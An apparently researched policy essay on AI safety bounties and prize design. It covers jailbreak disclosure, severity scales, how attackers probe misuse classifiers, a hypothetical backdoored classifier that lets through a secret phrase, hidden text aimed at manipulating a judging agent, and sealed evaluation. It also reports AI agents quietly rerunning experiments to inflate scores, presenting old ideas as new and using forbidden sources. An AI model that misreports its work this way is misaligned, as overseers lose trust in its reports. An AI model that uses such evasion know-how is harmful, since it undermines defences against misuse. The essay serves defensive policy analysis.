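Patrick Levermore considered how these programmes might work in a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, before most of them existed. Levermore preferred a format in which an independent organisation or a government would define dangerous abilities and pay members of the public up to $1 million for showing that a publicly available model had them. In a second format, a company would ask the public for examples of bad behaviour, and an expert panel would award up to $10,000 for each. A third would give about 20 trusted testers a week with a company's private systems and offer prizes of up to $100,000.

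Levermore compared three disclosure options. Publishing every report would raise awareness of AI risks but could give attackers working examples. Keeping every report secret would prevent that but would deprive other researchers of useful evidence. Levermore preferred to publish reports by default and withhold dangerous details, with the judges publicly explaining why they withheld anything. This takes more work, and Levermore worried that it would also give companies an excuse to publish nothing. Only the format for trusted testers allowed complete secrecy.

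The current biology bounties have the precise target of Levermore's first format and the vetted entrants and secrecy of the last. They leave out the independent organisation, so the company that built the safeguard also decides whether someone has broken it.

Levermore's main example was OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, which asked the public to submit problematic answers from the chatbot. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and gave 20 prizes, each worth $500 in credits for using its models. A panel of its staff looked for entries that improved its understanding of real-world risks, raised something new, or suggested better ways to collect feedback.

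One researcher told Levermore that none of the entries gave OpenAI's researchers a valuable new insight, although some added examples of known problems. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would have asked each entrant for several examples of the same fault. OpenAI's staff spent about two working days on the criteria and a few more on judging. If "a few" means three, and one person did all the judging, each entry got about a minute. We can therefore learn little from the result about what the public can find, but it is good evidence that a sponsor needs to plan the judging before inviting entries.

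OpenAI had not published the entries when Levermore wrote. Some entrants might otherwise have posted their examples online, where other researchers could have used them.

### The case for confidentiality and its costs

A universal jailbreak is dangerous to publish because anyone who reads it can try it. Even after a company fixes the flaw, a variation could work on its next model or on another company's. Anthropic therefore has a reasonable argument for restricting disclosure of jailbreaks it has already dealt with. But this doesn't justify a permanent ban on discussing all of them, because some fixes will hold and other developers may need to know about those that don't.

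Confidentiality can also hide problems that the public ought to know about. Akash Wasil told Levermore that people who published the strange and threatening behaviour of Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had caused very little harm and got policymakers interested in AI risks. A bounty that paid them to stay silent would have prevented that publicity. Levermore thought bounties were less likely than private audits to hide problems, because unknown members of the public have fewer contracts and personal ties to keep them quiet. That no longer holds once a company requires every participant to sign a confidentiality agreement.

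Wasil's example supports publishing embarrassing behaviour more than publishing instructions for getting weapons advice out of a model. But a company can keep such instructions secret and still announce how many valid reports it received, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. The current agreements let the company decide whether to release this information.

Alex Rice of HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's bounties, argued to Levermore that well-resourced criminals would find any serious weakness anyway, so a bounty improves the chance that someone well-intentioned finds it first. This is persuasive if the company can fix the weakness quickly. If it can't, the finder has to keep a dangerous secret for a long time, and each additional finder makes a leak more likely.

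### Who decides whether a flaw is serious?

Anthropic awards its biology bounties at its sole discretion, using its own scale for how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. A tester who disagrees can't show the evidence to anyone else. Even outside a confidential programme, the company's own review may be the main evidence. SecurityWeek's Eduard Kovacs reported that Anthropic rejected one outside researcher's claim to have bypassed the safeguards of its Fable 5 model. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but its conclusion would have been more convincing if an independent reviewer had agreed.

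Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations test its safeguards for thousands of hours, and it reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model. An Anthropic source said the company had 90 minutes to comply and received no details of the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official said earlier talks had gone on for hours. Users lost access to Fable 5 that evening, and it returned about two weeks later.

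Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, pointing out that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious one is. The scale adds together four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

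A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last measure. That makes sense as an estimate of the immediate danger, because fewer attackers know the technique. But a company could then lower a flaw's rating by keeping its finder quiet, even though someone else might discover the flaw independently. Reviewers may raise the final rating if the company has no quick fix, which partly guards against this.

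### Legal protection and shared reporting

Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so researchers who test a model outside a bounty may lose access to it or face a legal threat for doing useful work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow reasonable disclosure rules. They would also protect those people's accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance or by offering a fair appeal.

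The second protection matters because a promise not to sue is of little use to a researcher who has lost access to the model. Independent approval would also stop a company from admitting only researchers it expects to be friendly. But a criminal could claim to be doing research, so somebody still has to check who the researchers are and what they do.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, broader reporting programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, but under Anthropic's bounty terms the finder needs permission to warn those competitors.

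The companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI promised legal protection for research on model safety as well as security, though its bounty did not pay for safety research. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith security research, but reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith. Its policy also excludes jailbreaks, so someone who tests the model's safeguards uninvited probably shouldn't rely on it.

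Anthropic has also taken some steps towards shared reporting. After Fable 5 returned, it promised to tell the US government quickly about jailbreaks it discovers and to have staff monitor its reporting channels around the clock, according to The Decoder. It also opened a HackerOne channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it is developing its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. These steps should spread warnings faster among large companies and government agencies, but they do less for independent researchers, who still need a company's permission to discuss what they found in its private bounty.

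### What carries over to method prizes

A flaw report loses value once the developer fixes the flaw or other people can find it easily. Anthropic's draft scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

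A safety method stays valuable as long as developers use it, and there may be no repair to wait for before publishing. A fixed limit on secrecy, such as 90 days, would make little sense for a misuse classifier that was still protecting users after the limit expired.

Secrecy also does more harm when it covers a method that other developers could use, whereas a flaw report has served most of its purpose once the affected company fixes the flaw. Anthropic's bounty terms would be particularly unsuitable for a method prize because the company could use and publish an entry without paying for it, and the entrant would probably need permission to offer it elsewhere. Someone who reports a jailbreak gives up less under these terms, since few people besides the affected developers have a legitimate use for the jailbreak.

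Some features of the bounties would work for either kind of reward. Sponsors can vet people before showing them dangerous test questions, as both companies do, and can let participants mention their involvement to future employers. They can also require proof before reviewing an entry. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration and lets staff close unproven reports written by AI, which helps with the problem that ended curl's bounty, too many poor submissions.

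A method prize can also depend less on the sponsor's judgement. Anthropic has to grade how dangerous a model's answers are, and an outsider would need to see those answers to check the grade. An independent body could run an entrant's classifier on a hidden test set and report how many harmful requests it missed and how many harmless ones it blocked. The entrant could then dispute a score without revealing the method to the public.

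## Does withholding source code keep a sensitive method under control?

Keeping source code private slows people who want to copy a method, but it gives a sponsor little lasting control if the rules also require a complete description. Netflix's rules called for publishing a description detailed enough to reproduce the method, but not the code. This protected a team's programming work but not its ideas, which companies such as Pandora used.

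That arrangement was reasonable for film recommendations, since nobody could do much harm with a better recommender. A sponsor with a sensitive safety method needs to know how hard it is to rebuild a working program from the description, especially now that AI agents can do much of the work.

### How well can AI agents rebuild a method from a description?

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. The agents had up to 12 hours and one graphics processor, and they could search the web but could not use the authors' own code. The researchers ran each agent's program on a clean machine, and an AI judge marked it against detailed criteria that one of the original paper's authors had helped to write. An agent could earn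 partial credit for code that looked right even if its results did not match.

The best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. People who had or were studying for machine-learning doctorates scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same three papers and made little progress after its first hour.

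Those models are now old. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ReproAgent*, report a score of 73.7% on a lighter version of PaperBench, on which o1 had scored 43.4%. This version checks only whether the code appears to implement the method, without running it. Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on it were only weakly correlated with its scores on the full test, so 73.7% does not mean that agents can rebuild nearly three quarters of methods. But Hu and colleagues' system fills gaps in a paper with code from related projects that the paper cites, and a team that withholds its own code has no control over code that other teams have released.

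Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, set a stricter test with 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. They chose one numerical result from each paper in advance. An agent succeeded only if its own experiment came close enough to that number. The researchers grouped the papers by what their authors had released:

| What the authors released | Papers | Share that the best agent reproduced |
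|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

Missing code is therefore still an obstacle, although the groups contain different papers, and researchers who don't release code may also describe their methods less completely. The gap between papers with and without weights is small enough to be due to chance.

The test probably understates what a determined copier could do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and gave each of their four agents only one attempt at each paper, at an average of about $12 per attempt. If each attempt at a method had an independent 15% chance of success, ten attempts would cost around $120 and succeed at least once about 80% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that misreads a paper once may well misread it again, but a determined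 copier could afford far more than ten.

Agents may also fail because they give up too early. In *RECLAIM*, failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) used automatic checks to stop agents from finishing until they had evidence for every claim. The agents could not use the original code, but they completed all 12 runs, on four papers, and matched all 158 claims. However, the agents chose the claims and set the standard for a match, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Some of the papers also date from 2016 and 2017, so the models' training data may have included other implementations.

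Withholding source code will probably give less protection in future. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are getting better at skills used in AI research and that their progress is becoming harder to measure. A classifier that is at first hard to rebuild from its published description may become easy to rebuild while its developers are still using it.

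A sponsor that enforces Netflix's standard for descriptions also makes copying easier. Many conference papers omit details, but a prizewinner's description is supposed to include everything that matters. If the sponsor checks for omissions, as Chen and colleagues' AI monitor did, the winning method should be much easier to rebuild than one from a typical paper in *RECLAIM*. A public description that is complete enough for honest researchers to reproduce a method is also complete enough for others to do so.

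### What is still hard to rebuild?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate highly cited AI studies by hand, spending up to 40 hours on each. Failure was most closely associated with online datasets that did not match the ones in the papers, and with papers that did not explain how the researchers had divided the data for training and testing. A team might therefore protect a misuse classifier more by withholding the training examples than by withholding the program that learns from them.

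Gundersen and colleagues had data but no code for 15 of the studies. For ten of those, they listed time as a reason for getting no further, though that category includes some cases where they lacked the hardware. AI agents are likely to reduce the time problem more than the other obstacles, because several can work on the same paper day and night.

Tuning is harder to recover. Hu and colleagues note that papers often omit a software library's default settings or the usual data preparation because their authors take these for granted. Hans and Bilionis add that random starting values and the exact training examples are often missing too. Sill spent weeks on such details during the Netflix Prize. An agent can try many combinations of settings with little effort, but it needs something like a published score to identify a good one.

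An attacker may not need an exact copy. In *RECLAIM*, 76 of the 400 attempts ran the right experiment but got a result outside the permitted range. A scientist checking a claim would count those as failures, but someone practising ways around a misuse classifier could still learn a lot from a slightly less accurate copy if it made similar mistakes.

The cost of computing protects only methods that need a lot of it. Salunkhe and colleagues limited their test to experiments that needed at most 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which would cost about $190 at their prices. The agents rarely came close to using their full computing allowance. Chen and colleagues' training procedures took only half an hour on one processor, so the cost would hardly deter anyone from copying them. A procedure that worked only on a very large model would be too expensive for most individuals, but not for a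 rival AI company.

Withholding the idea itself may protect a method better than withholding its code. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for training speed, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, apparently because it had memorised the published paper, but it still did not match the human method.

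This was a single technique, and people may find an idea that these models missed. But Astra's advantage came from the kind of information that Netflix published, and Astra did not need the researchers' program.

### Should a defence still work when attackers know its design?

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should have to remain secret, because users can change a key easily but cannot quickly replace a whole system. Modern cryptography relies on this idea, now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Anyone can read the design of AES, a common encryption standard, but someone guessing its key has at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try (about 3 followed by 38 zeros). Publishing the design also lets experts look for weaknesses before people depend on it.

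The principle is a good reason not to trust a secret AI defence that outsiders have not tested. TSAIL's image classifier, for example, seemed excellent until Athalye and Carlini attacked the published version.

But a misuse classifier has nothing that works like an encryption key. It misses some harmful requests, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. At the smaller HaloGuard's miss rate of 9.5%, an attacker who tried ten wordings of a request would get at least one through about 63% of the time, if each attempt were independent. Different wordings of one request are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, though still far higher than the chance of guessing a key.

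Keeping a detector secret can therefore be useful, as Facebook concluded about its own deepfake detector. Attackers without a copy have to experiment on the live system, where the company can notice repeated attempts and suspend accounts. If they have a copy, they can experiment privately until they find a request that works. Even an imperfect copy helps, because an attack that works on one system often works on another, as happened in the 2017 contest on adversarial images.

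A team can follow Kerckhoffs's principle when designing and testing a defence and still not publish everything afterwards. It could pay attackers who know the full design to try to break the classifier, fix the flaws they find, and then keep the details private so that real attackers start with less information. Secrecy is a poor substitute for this testing, because without it nobody could tell a strong classifier from one that no capable person had tried to break.

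The team also needs a plan for a leak. It could retrain the classifier on new examples, which would be slower and more expensive than changing an encryption key but easier than inventing a new method. The new classifier might make some of the same mistakes as the old one, so the team would have to test it against attacks that had worked on the old one.

### Which parts of a safety method are sensitive?

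The Netflix rule protects the source code. This works poorly for some safety methods, because the danger may lie in a list of questions or in the idea itself. The table gives a reasonable starting point for five kinds of method.

| Safety method | Sensitive part | Publish the description? | Publish the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Trained weights, examples, detailed rules and known gaps | Yes, but only the general approach | Only if it reveals none of the sensitive parts |
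| Private test | Questions and answers | Yes, without the questions | Yes, without the questions |
| Finding about a dangerous ability | The technique that brings it out | No, only that it exists and how serious it is | No |
| Training procedure | Usually nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability tool | Sometimes the idea | Yes, unless it could greatly increase capability | Same answer as for the description |

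HaloGuard is a misuse classifier. An attacker gains little from knowing that its developers paired each harmful example with a harmless one. The 2,940 subcategories in its rules are more useful, because an attacker can look for a topic the developers missed. A general description would therefore be safer than the complete one that Netflix required. Astroware AI nevertheless released HaloGuard's weights, which let small developers use a classifier they might not have been able to build. That may be worth the added risk if those developers would otherwise have no protection, but a company guarding a much more dangerous model could reasonably keep its classifier's weights private.

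A sponsor can explain how it wrote and scored a test without revealing the questions. Starace and colleagues published the 20 papers in PaperBench but kept another set for internal use. They warned that future models might absorb published solutions during training. Owen and Bye had this problem before they had finished writing up their results, when companies released models that appeared to know the answer. A ban on looking things up helps only if somebody enforces it. In PaperBench, agents used forbidden sources in ten of 646 runs, and the researchers scored those runs as zero.

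Publishing a test question can spoil it, and some questions are also dangerous to publish. A detailed laboratory problem about a virus could teach a reader something harmful, so a sponsor might have to withhold it even after retiring the test. For harmless subjects, a sponsor can publish old questions and write new ones. Salunkhe and colleagues designed *RECLAIM* so that researchers can rebuild it each year from new conference papers.

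A universal jailbreak may involve no source code to withhold, because a few sentences can contain the whole technique. The Netflix rule would require publishing a description of the method, which in this case is the part that should be withheld. Even announcing that the flaw exists would let attackers know there is something to find, so the developer may need time to respond before any announcement.

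It is usually best to publish both the description and the code of a training procedure, such as one that makes models honest, so that other developers can adopt it. Knowing how a company trained its model does not let a user change that model. Someone could reverse the training objective to make an openly available model more deceptive, but people can already train such models to misbehave, so the added risk is probably small. If the procedure relies on hidden tests to catch misbehaviour, the developer should keep those tests private, because the next model could learn to recognise them if they ended up in its training data.

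Interpretability tools help researchers work out what is happening inside an AI model. A tool that reveals deception could be very valuable for safety, but if it also shows which parts of a model contribute most to its performance, developers could use it to build more capable systems. Withholding the code would do little to prevent this, since AI companies have the engineers and computing power to rebuild a tool from a good description. Doing so would delay a university group longer than it would a company.

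The sponsor therefore has to decide whether to reveal the idea at all. For most interpretability work, the benefit to safety research probably justifies publishing both the description and the code. If a tool seems likely to speed up AI development substantially, the sponsor could share it privately with a few safety teams. However, it is hard to judge whether a tool will have that effect before anyone has used it much.

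### What outsiders lose without the code

Withholding code also makes it harder for honest people to check a method. Gundersen and colleagues fully or partly reproduced six of seven studies when they had both code and data, but only five of 15 when they had data alone. The samples are small, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 16. Researchers who share code may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the gap. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) uses these two success rates to estimate the reproducibility of a decade of AI papers, so its estimates have the same weaknesses.

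Gundersen and colleagues found no link between how well code was documented and whether the results were reproduced, and even incomplete code helped. A sponsor that wants others to check a winning method should therefore not delay publication so the team can polish its code.

Social science research suggests the same. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that agents reproduced a large share of published findings when they had the original data and code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents worked without the original code, and the strongest models matched just over 40% of the coefficients and standard errors exactly after rounding. The comparison is rough because the tests used different papers, and the one that supplied code included only results that people had already reproduced.

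A description can also be wrong. Owen and Bye's agents reran nearly identical experiments until random variation improved their scores, and mentioned this in their reports only in passing or not at all. They also presented existing ideas as new. Prize entrants who use AI agents could submit similar accounts without realising it. Someone reading only the description probably wouldn't notice these problems, but a judge might if they had access to the code and the record of experiments.

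People can now check papers' claims on a large scale if enough material is available. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes an event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference. In 19 days, they verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, fully reproduced 266 papers, and falsified or disputed at least one claim in 23%. Their verdicts were not always reliable, since independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Missing materials were among the obstacles.

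This kind of checking is especially valuable for a safety method, because a developer who trusts a bad one may release a dangerous model. Judges can look for problems in private, as Netflix's did, but they see the method for only a few weeks and may have no reason to look again. A secret method also doesn't benefit from later discoveries by outsiders, such as the attack that broke TSAIL's defence.

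Withholding code also makes a method harder to adopt. A small company that receives only a description of a prizewinning classifier has to rebuild it, collect new examples and work out whether any loss of accuracy comes from its own mistakes or the original team's. Large AI companies have the resources to do this, but smaller ones may not, so the least protected systems could go without a defence that already exists.

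### The private data Netflix released

The worst leak in the Netflix Prize came from the data that Netflix gave entrants. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew a little about a customer's film ratings could often find that customer's full record in the data.

Their program compared what an attacker knew with every customer's record. It gave higher scores to records with similar ratings on similar dates, and it gave more weight to rarely rated films:

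weight of a film = 1 / log(number of customers who rated it)

With base-10 logarithms, a film rated by 100 customers would have a weight of 0.5, and one rated by 100,000 would have a weight of 0.2. Knowing that someone rated a famous comedy narrows the search only slightly, because many people have rated it, while a match on an obscure film narrows it much more.

The program accepted the best match only if its score was well ahead of the second-best. This mattered because Netflix had released the records of only about one customer in eight, so the person might not be in the data. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the right record and ran the program again, it usually reported correctly that there was no match.

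An attacker who knew eight of a customer's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, could pick out the right record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough to identify 68% of records. For the rest, those two ratings reduced nearly half a million candidates to the equivalent of about eight. An attacker first had to learn some of a person's ratings, so these figures don't mean that anyone could name 99% of the customers. But people mention films to colleagues and post reviews under their own names. Narayanan and Shmatikov used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to identify the Netflix records of known users, and these records revealed their apparent political views.

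Netflix had altered some of the data to prevent this, but it noted in the rules that Cinematch's error was the same, to four decimal places, on the altered data as on the original. The changes had hardly affected the data's usefulness for predicting ratings, and they did little to hide customers. Narayanan and Shmatikov argue that, in general, changes large enough to hide people would also make the data much less useful to researchers.

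After awarding the $1 million in September 2009, Netflix confirmed plans for a second contest. It cancelled them on 12 March 2010, according to the Associated Press article *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010). A lawsuit had accused the company of breaking a federal law that bars video rental firms from disclosing what their customers watch. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, had also asked Netflix how a second contest would affect customers' privacy.

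Cancelling the second contest could not undo the first release, because Netflix could not retrieve the data that entrants had downloaded. Narayanan and Shmatikov also pointed out that the harm could continue for years, because a customer who had been linked to a record could later open an anonymous account elsewhere, mention a few of the same films and be identified again.

A sponsor of a safety prize may have to give entrants even more sensitive material, such as examples of harmful requests, questions about viruses or access to a model without its usual safeguards. Before releasing anything, the sponsor should consider what a hostile entrant could learn by combining the material with public information, and assume that it can never get the material back. Removing the dangerous details may not solve the problem, because a classifier trained only on mild requests might miss the serious ones.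 Stanford's contest on predicting AI systems' answers avoided part of this risk by running entrants' programs on private test data. But entrants also need training examples, which Netflix had to release.

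## What terms would suit a prize for sensitive safety methods?

A sponsor can pay for a sensitive method without publishing it. A machine can score the entries, a few outsiders bound by strict terms can read the best ones, and an independent panel can decide what the public may see. The sponsor should also take a licence that covers every AI developer able to protect the details, since attackers will otherwise turn to models that lack the method. Under these terms, a $1 million prize might cost another $855,000 to administer, and for many problems a grant or a contract would be better value.

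### Testing a program without reading it

In a sealed evaluation, entrants upload a program, and the sponsor's computers run it on test data that the entrants never see. Kaggle's code contests work this way. The DREAM Challenges, a series of biomedical contests, have also let programs train on private data. In one that opened in 2016, entrants submitted programs that trained on breast X-rays that the entrants could not download.

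A safety sponsor could use the same arrangement to avoid releasing dangerous training data. Developers could train a misuse classifier on real requests for help with a weapon without ever reading them. But they would find the classifier's mistakes harder to fix, because they could not look at the examples it got wrong.

The sponsor also has to stop entrants' programs from leaking the test. If entrants receive error messages, a program can copy hidden questions into one. The safest arrangement is for the program to return only "allow" or "block" for each request, and for the sponsor to tell the team only its total score.

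Entrants face the opposite risk, that whoever runs the machines could copy their programs. An independent testing body would have less reason to copy them than an AI company would, but it could still make mistakes. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that the test set-ups of two outside partners had let its models act beyond the intended boundaries. A body that runs strangers' programs needs machines with no internet connection and staff who know how to isolate them.

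A sealed test also can't rule out sabotage. A hostile entrant could submit an excellent classifier that lets through any request containing a secret phrase, and the test would almost certainly miss it. Somebody has to read the winning code and use it to retrain the classifier on clean data. Stanford AIMS planned a similar sequence for its 2026 contest, with automatic scoring for three months and a manual review of the top submissions after the deadline.

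### Can secure hardware replace trust in the sponsor?

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer chip that runs a program even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such hardware to solve Arrow's disclosure paradox.

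In their scheme, an inventor and a buyer each send an AI agent into the protected environment. The inventor's agent shows the whole idea to the buyer's agent, which evaluates it and offers a price. If both agents accept, the hardware releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor at the same time. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything, so the buyer learns nothing it can use later.

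The agents might misjudge the price, so the scheme limits what the buyer's agent can spend and lets the inventor's agent reject a low offer. In one example, the spending limit kept the arrangement worthwhile for the buyer with errors up to 50% larger than it could otherwise tolerate. In a prize, the sponsor has already fixed the price, so the agents only need to decide whether an entry qualifies. An entrant could still hide text in the entry to manipulate the sponsor's agent, so an ordinary scoring program should make that decision wherever possible.

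A cryptographic alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A team could use one to prove that its classifier passed a test. But the sponsor would learn only about the properties it had thought to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who asks for proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expecting a forklift, and receives an elephant. Similarly, a sponsor could pay for an accurate classifier and then discover that it takes a minute to check each request.

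Secure hardware can fail too. To make theft harder, Stephenson and colleagues would split the secret among several hardware providers, so that a certain number of them would have to collude to steal it. In their model, theft doesn't pay as long as:

value of the secret ≤ k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

Here k is the number of providers who must collude, p is the chance of detecting each one's breach, and C is the penalty each pays if caught. With a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to about $111,000. If three providers must collude, the limit rises to about $1.1 million, just enough to cover a method worth as much as a $1 million prize.

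The calculation assumes that thieves want money. Someone who wants to get past a classifier to build a weapon might not care about the penalty, and a government might be able to pay it easily. The sponsor should therefore treat the hardware as one layer of protection and still limit who can get near the machines.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which evaluators used secure hardware to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The report cites measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia that put the computing overhead at under 5%, and finds that the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so outsiders still had to trust Google. The pilot ran on a single processor, and the model's score was never made public. It was still more realistic than a 2024 demonstration involving Anthropic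 and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used GPT-2, an old model, instead of a leading one.

A sponsor could try this now for a small classifier. For a method that trains a very large model, ordinary sealed machines run by an independent body seem more practical.

### Who reads the winning entry?

The judges who read the code should not work for the sponsor's product teams or for any company that might compete with the winner. They also need enough time and a way to keep their standards consistent. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging an AI safety event that drew 234 entries. The organisers suggested 20 to 30 minutes per report, including written feedback. Schipper read seven in one evening, and a script written to check the marks showed that the standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. A contest with few finalists can avoid this by having every judge read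 all the final entries and then reread the first.

Netflix let its reviewers use whatever they remembered from entries. A safety sponsor could instead forbid judges to use or disclose anything they learn from an entry, unless they already knew it, later learn it from a public source or develop it independently. The ban should end when the details become public, or after perhaps two years if the team wins nothing. InnoCentive's contracts are a precedent.

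Such a ban is hard to enforce, because nobody can make a judge forget an idea or easily prove where a later idea came from. The sponsor might also already be working on something similar. Before judging starts, the sponsor could leave a dated record of its related work with a lawyer, who would open it only if a team accused the sponsor of copying. This would protect both sides better than relying on people's memories.

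Entrants also have to trust the sponsor to pay. After John Harrison revealed the longitude clock, officials kept changing the conditions for the reward. According to Stephenson and colleagues, he waited forty years and needed the king's help to get it. More recently, the Future Fund, a charity financed through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work on the future of AI. After FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned, one of them, Nick Beckstead, told entrants that payment was now very unlikely.

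Oscar Delaney recommends in *AI safety prizes* that sponsors use a reputable funding body with little risk of bankruptcy. An escrow account would be safer still, because an independent holder would keep the money from the first day and release it when the judges confirmed the result, even if the sponsor no longer approved of the winner.

### Paying for work that stays private

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge for AI models, is a useful precedent for paying people whose work the public may never see. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI offered $500,000 for difficult questions: $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. The organisers planned to keep a small set private to catch models that had memorised the public questions, according to *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*. A model that scored much better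 on the public set than on the private one would probably have seen the answers.

People whose questions stayed private could still win money and become co-authors of *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a *Nature* paper describing an exam of 2,500 questions. Co-authorship matters because private work otherwise does little for a researcher's reputation. One contributor's web page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 12 accepted public questions, two private ones and a $500 prize.

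In this precedent, secrecy protected a test, which is easier to manage than secrecy that protects the public. The organisers avoided dangerous material by banning questions about virology and several kinds of weapons. The Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms* made the organisers the judges and their decisions final. Entrants had to confirm that they owned their work and were not revealing anyone else's secrets. A safety prize would need the same promise if employees of AI companies could enter. The page contains no licence or duty of secrecy, but it refers to terms and conditions that may have covered both.

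The organisers later paid people to report errors in the exam. Scale AI required them to use a private form and disqualified anyone who posted questions or errors publicly. This helped keep answers away from the models but also made it harder for outsiders to discuss how many questions were wrong.

For a sensitive method, the sponsor could publish in stages. On the day of the award, it would name the team, publish the method's scores and the size of the test, and describe the approach in general terms. A panel independent of the sponsor and of AI companies would then decide what else to release, based on which parts are sensitive.

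The panel should review its secrecy decisions every year, and whenever developers replace the method or somebody leaks it. Without a fixed date, secrecy can easily become permanent, because panel members expect blame if a published detail causes harm but little if a withheld one would have helped. The rules could require the panel to release everything at each review unless most members agree that release would cause a specific harm and explain that harm publicly in general terms.

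The sponsor should not control these decisions alone. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies judge jailbreak reports privately and have an incentive to play them down. A sponsor with a stake in the winning method would have a similar incentive to hide the method's faults.

Even a short announcement reveals some information. Stephenson and colleagues point out that merely learning that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rivals of the Manhattan Project avoid unproductive lines of research. Announcing that a classifier works reveals much less, since everyone knows that classifiers exist.

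The winner would have to keep the same details secret. This duty should cover only the parts the panel names, end when the panel releases them, and always allow the team to warn developers about a fault. Losing teams would remain free to publish, so one with a similar method could reveal most of what the sponsor was trying to protect. The sponsor could pay finalists to accept the same duty, but it would not bind teams that leave earlier.

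### Which developers may use the method?

Netflix's licence suited a company that wanted the winning algorithm for its own use. If an AI company took the same licence to a misuse classifier, every other developer would have to negotiate with the winning team, and some would not bother or could not pay. Attackers would then use the unprotected models, so the method might prevent little harm overall even if it worked perfectly for the licensed company.

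| Licence | Who may use the method | Who sees the details | What the team can still sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, with no right to sublicense | That company | Its engineers | Licences to every other developer |
| Every qualifying developer | Any developer that meets published security conditions | Those developers' engineers | Support, custom versions and licences for other uses |
| Public release | Everyone | Everyone | Support and custom versions |

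For a sensitive method, the licence open to every qualifying developer is usually best. The winner would keep ownership and give the sponsor a non-exclusive licence that it can pass on. The sponsor would have to offer the licence to every qualifying developer on the same terms and supply the code and weights with it, because developers can't use a secret program without a copy.

Each new copy makes a leak more likely. If every licensed developer independently has a 1% chance of leaking the method each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18% with 20 developers and 39% with 50. The security conditions could reduce the risk, but strict ones would exclude small companies, and a criminal could set up a company to apply.

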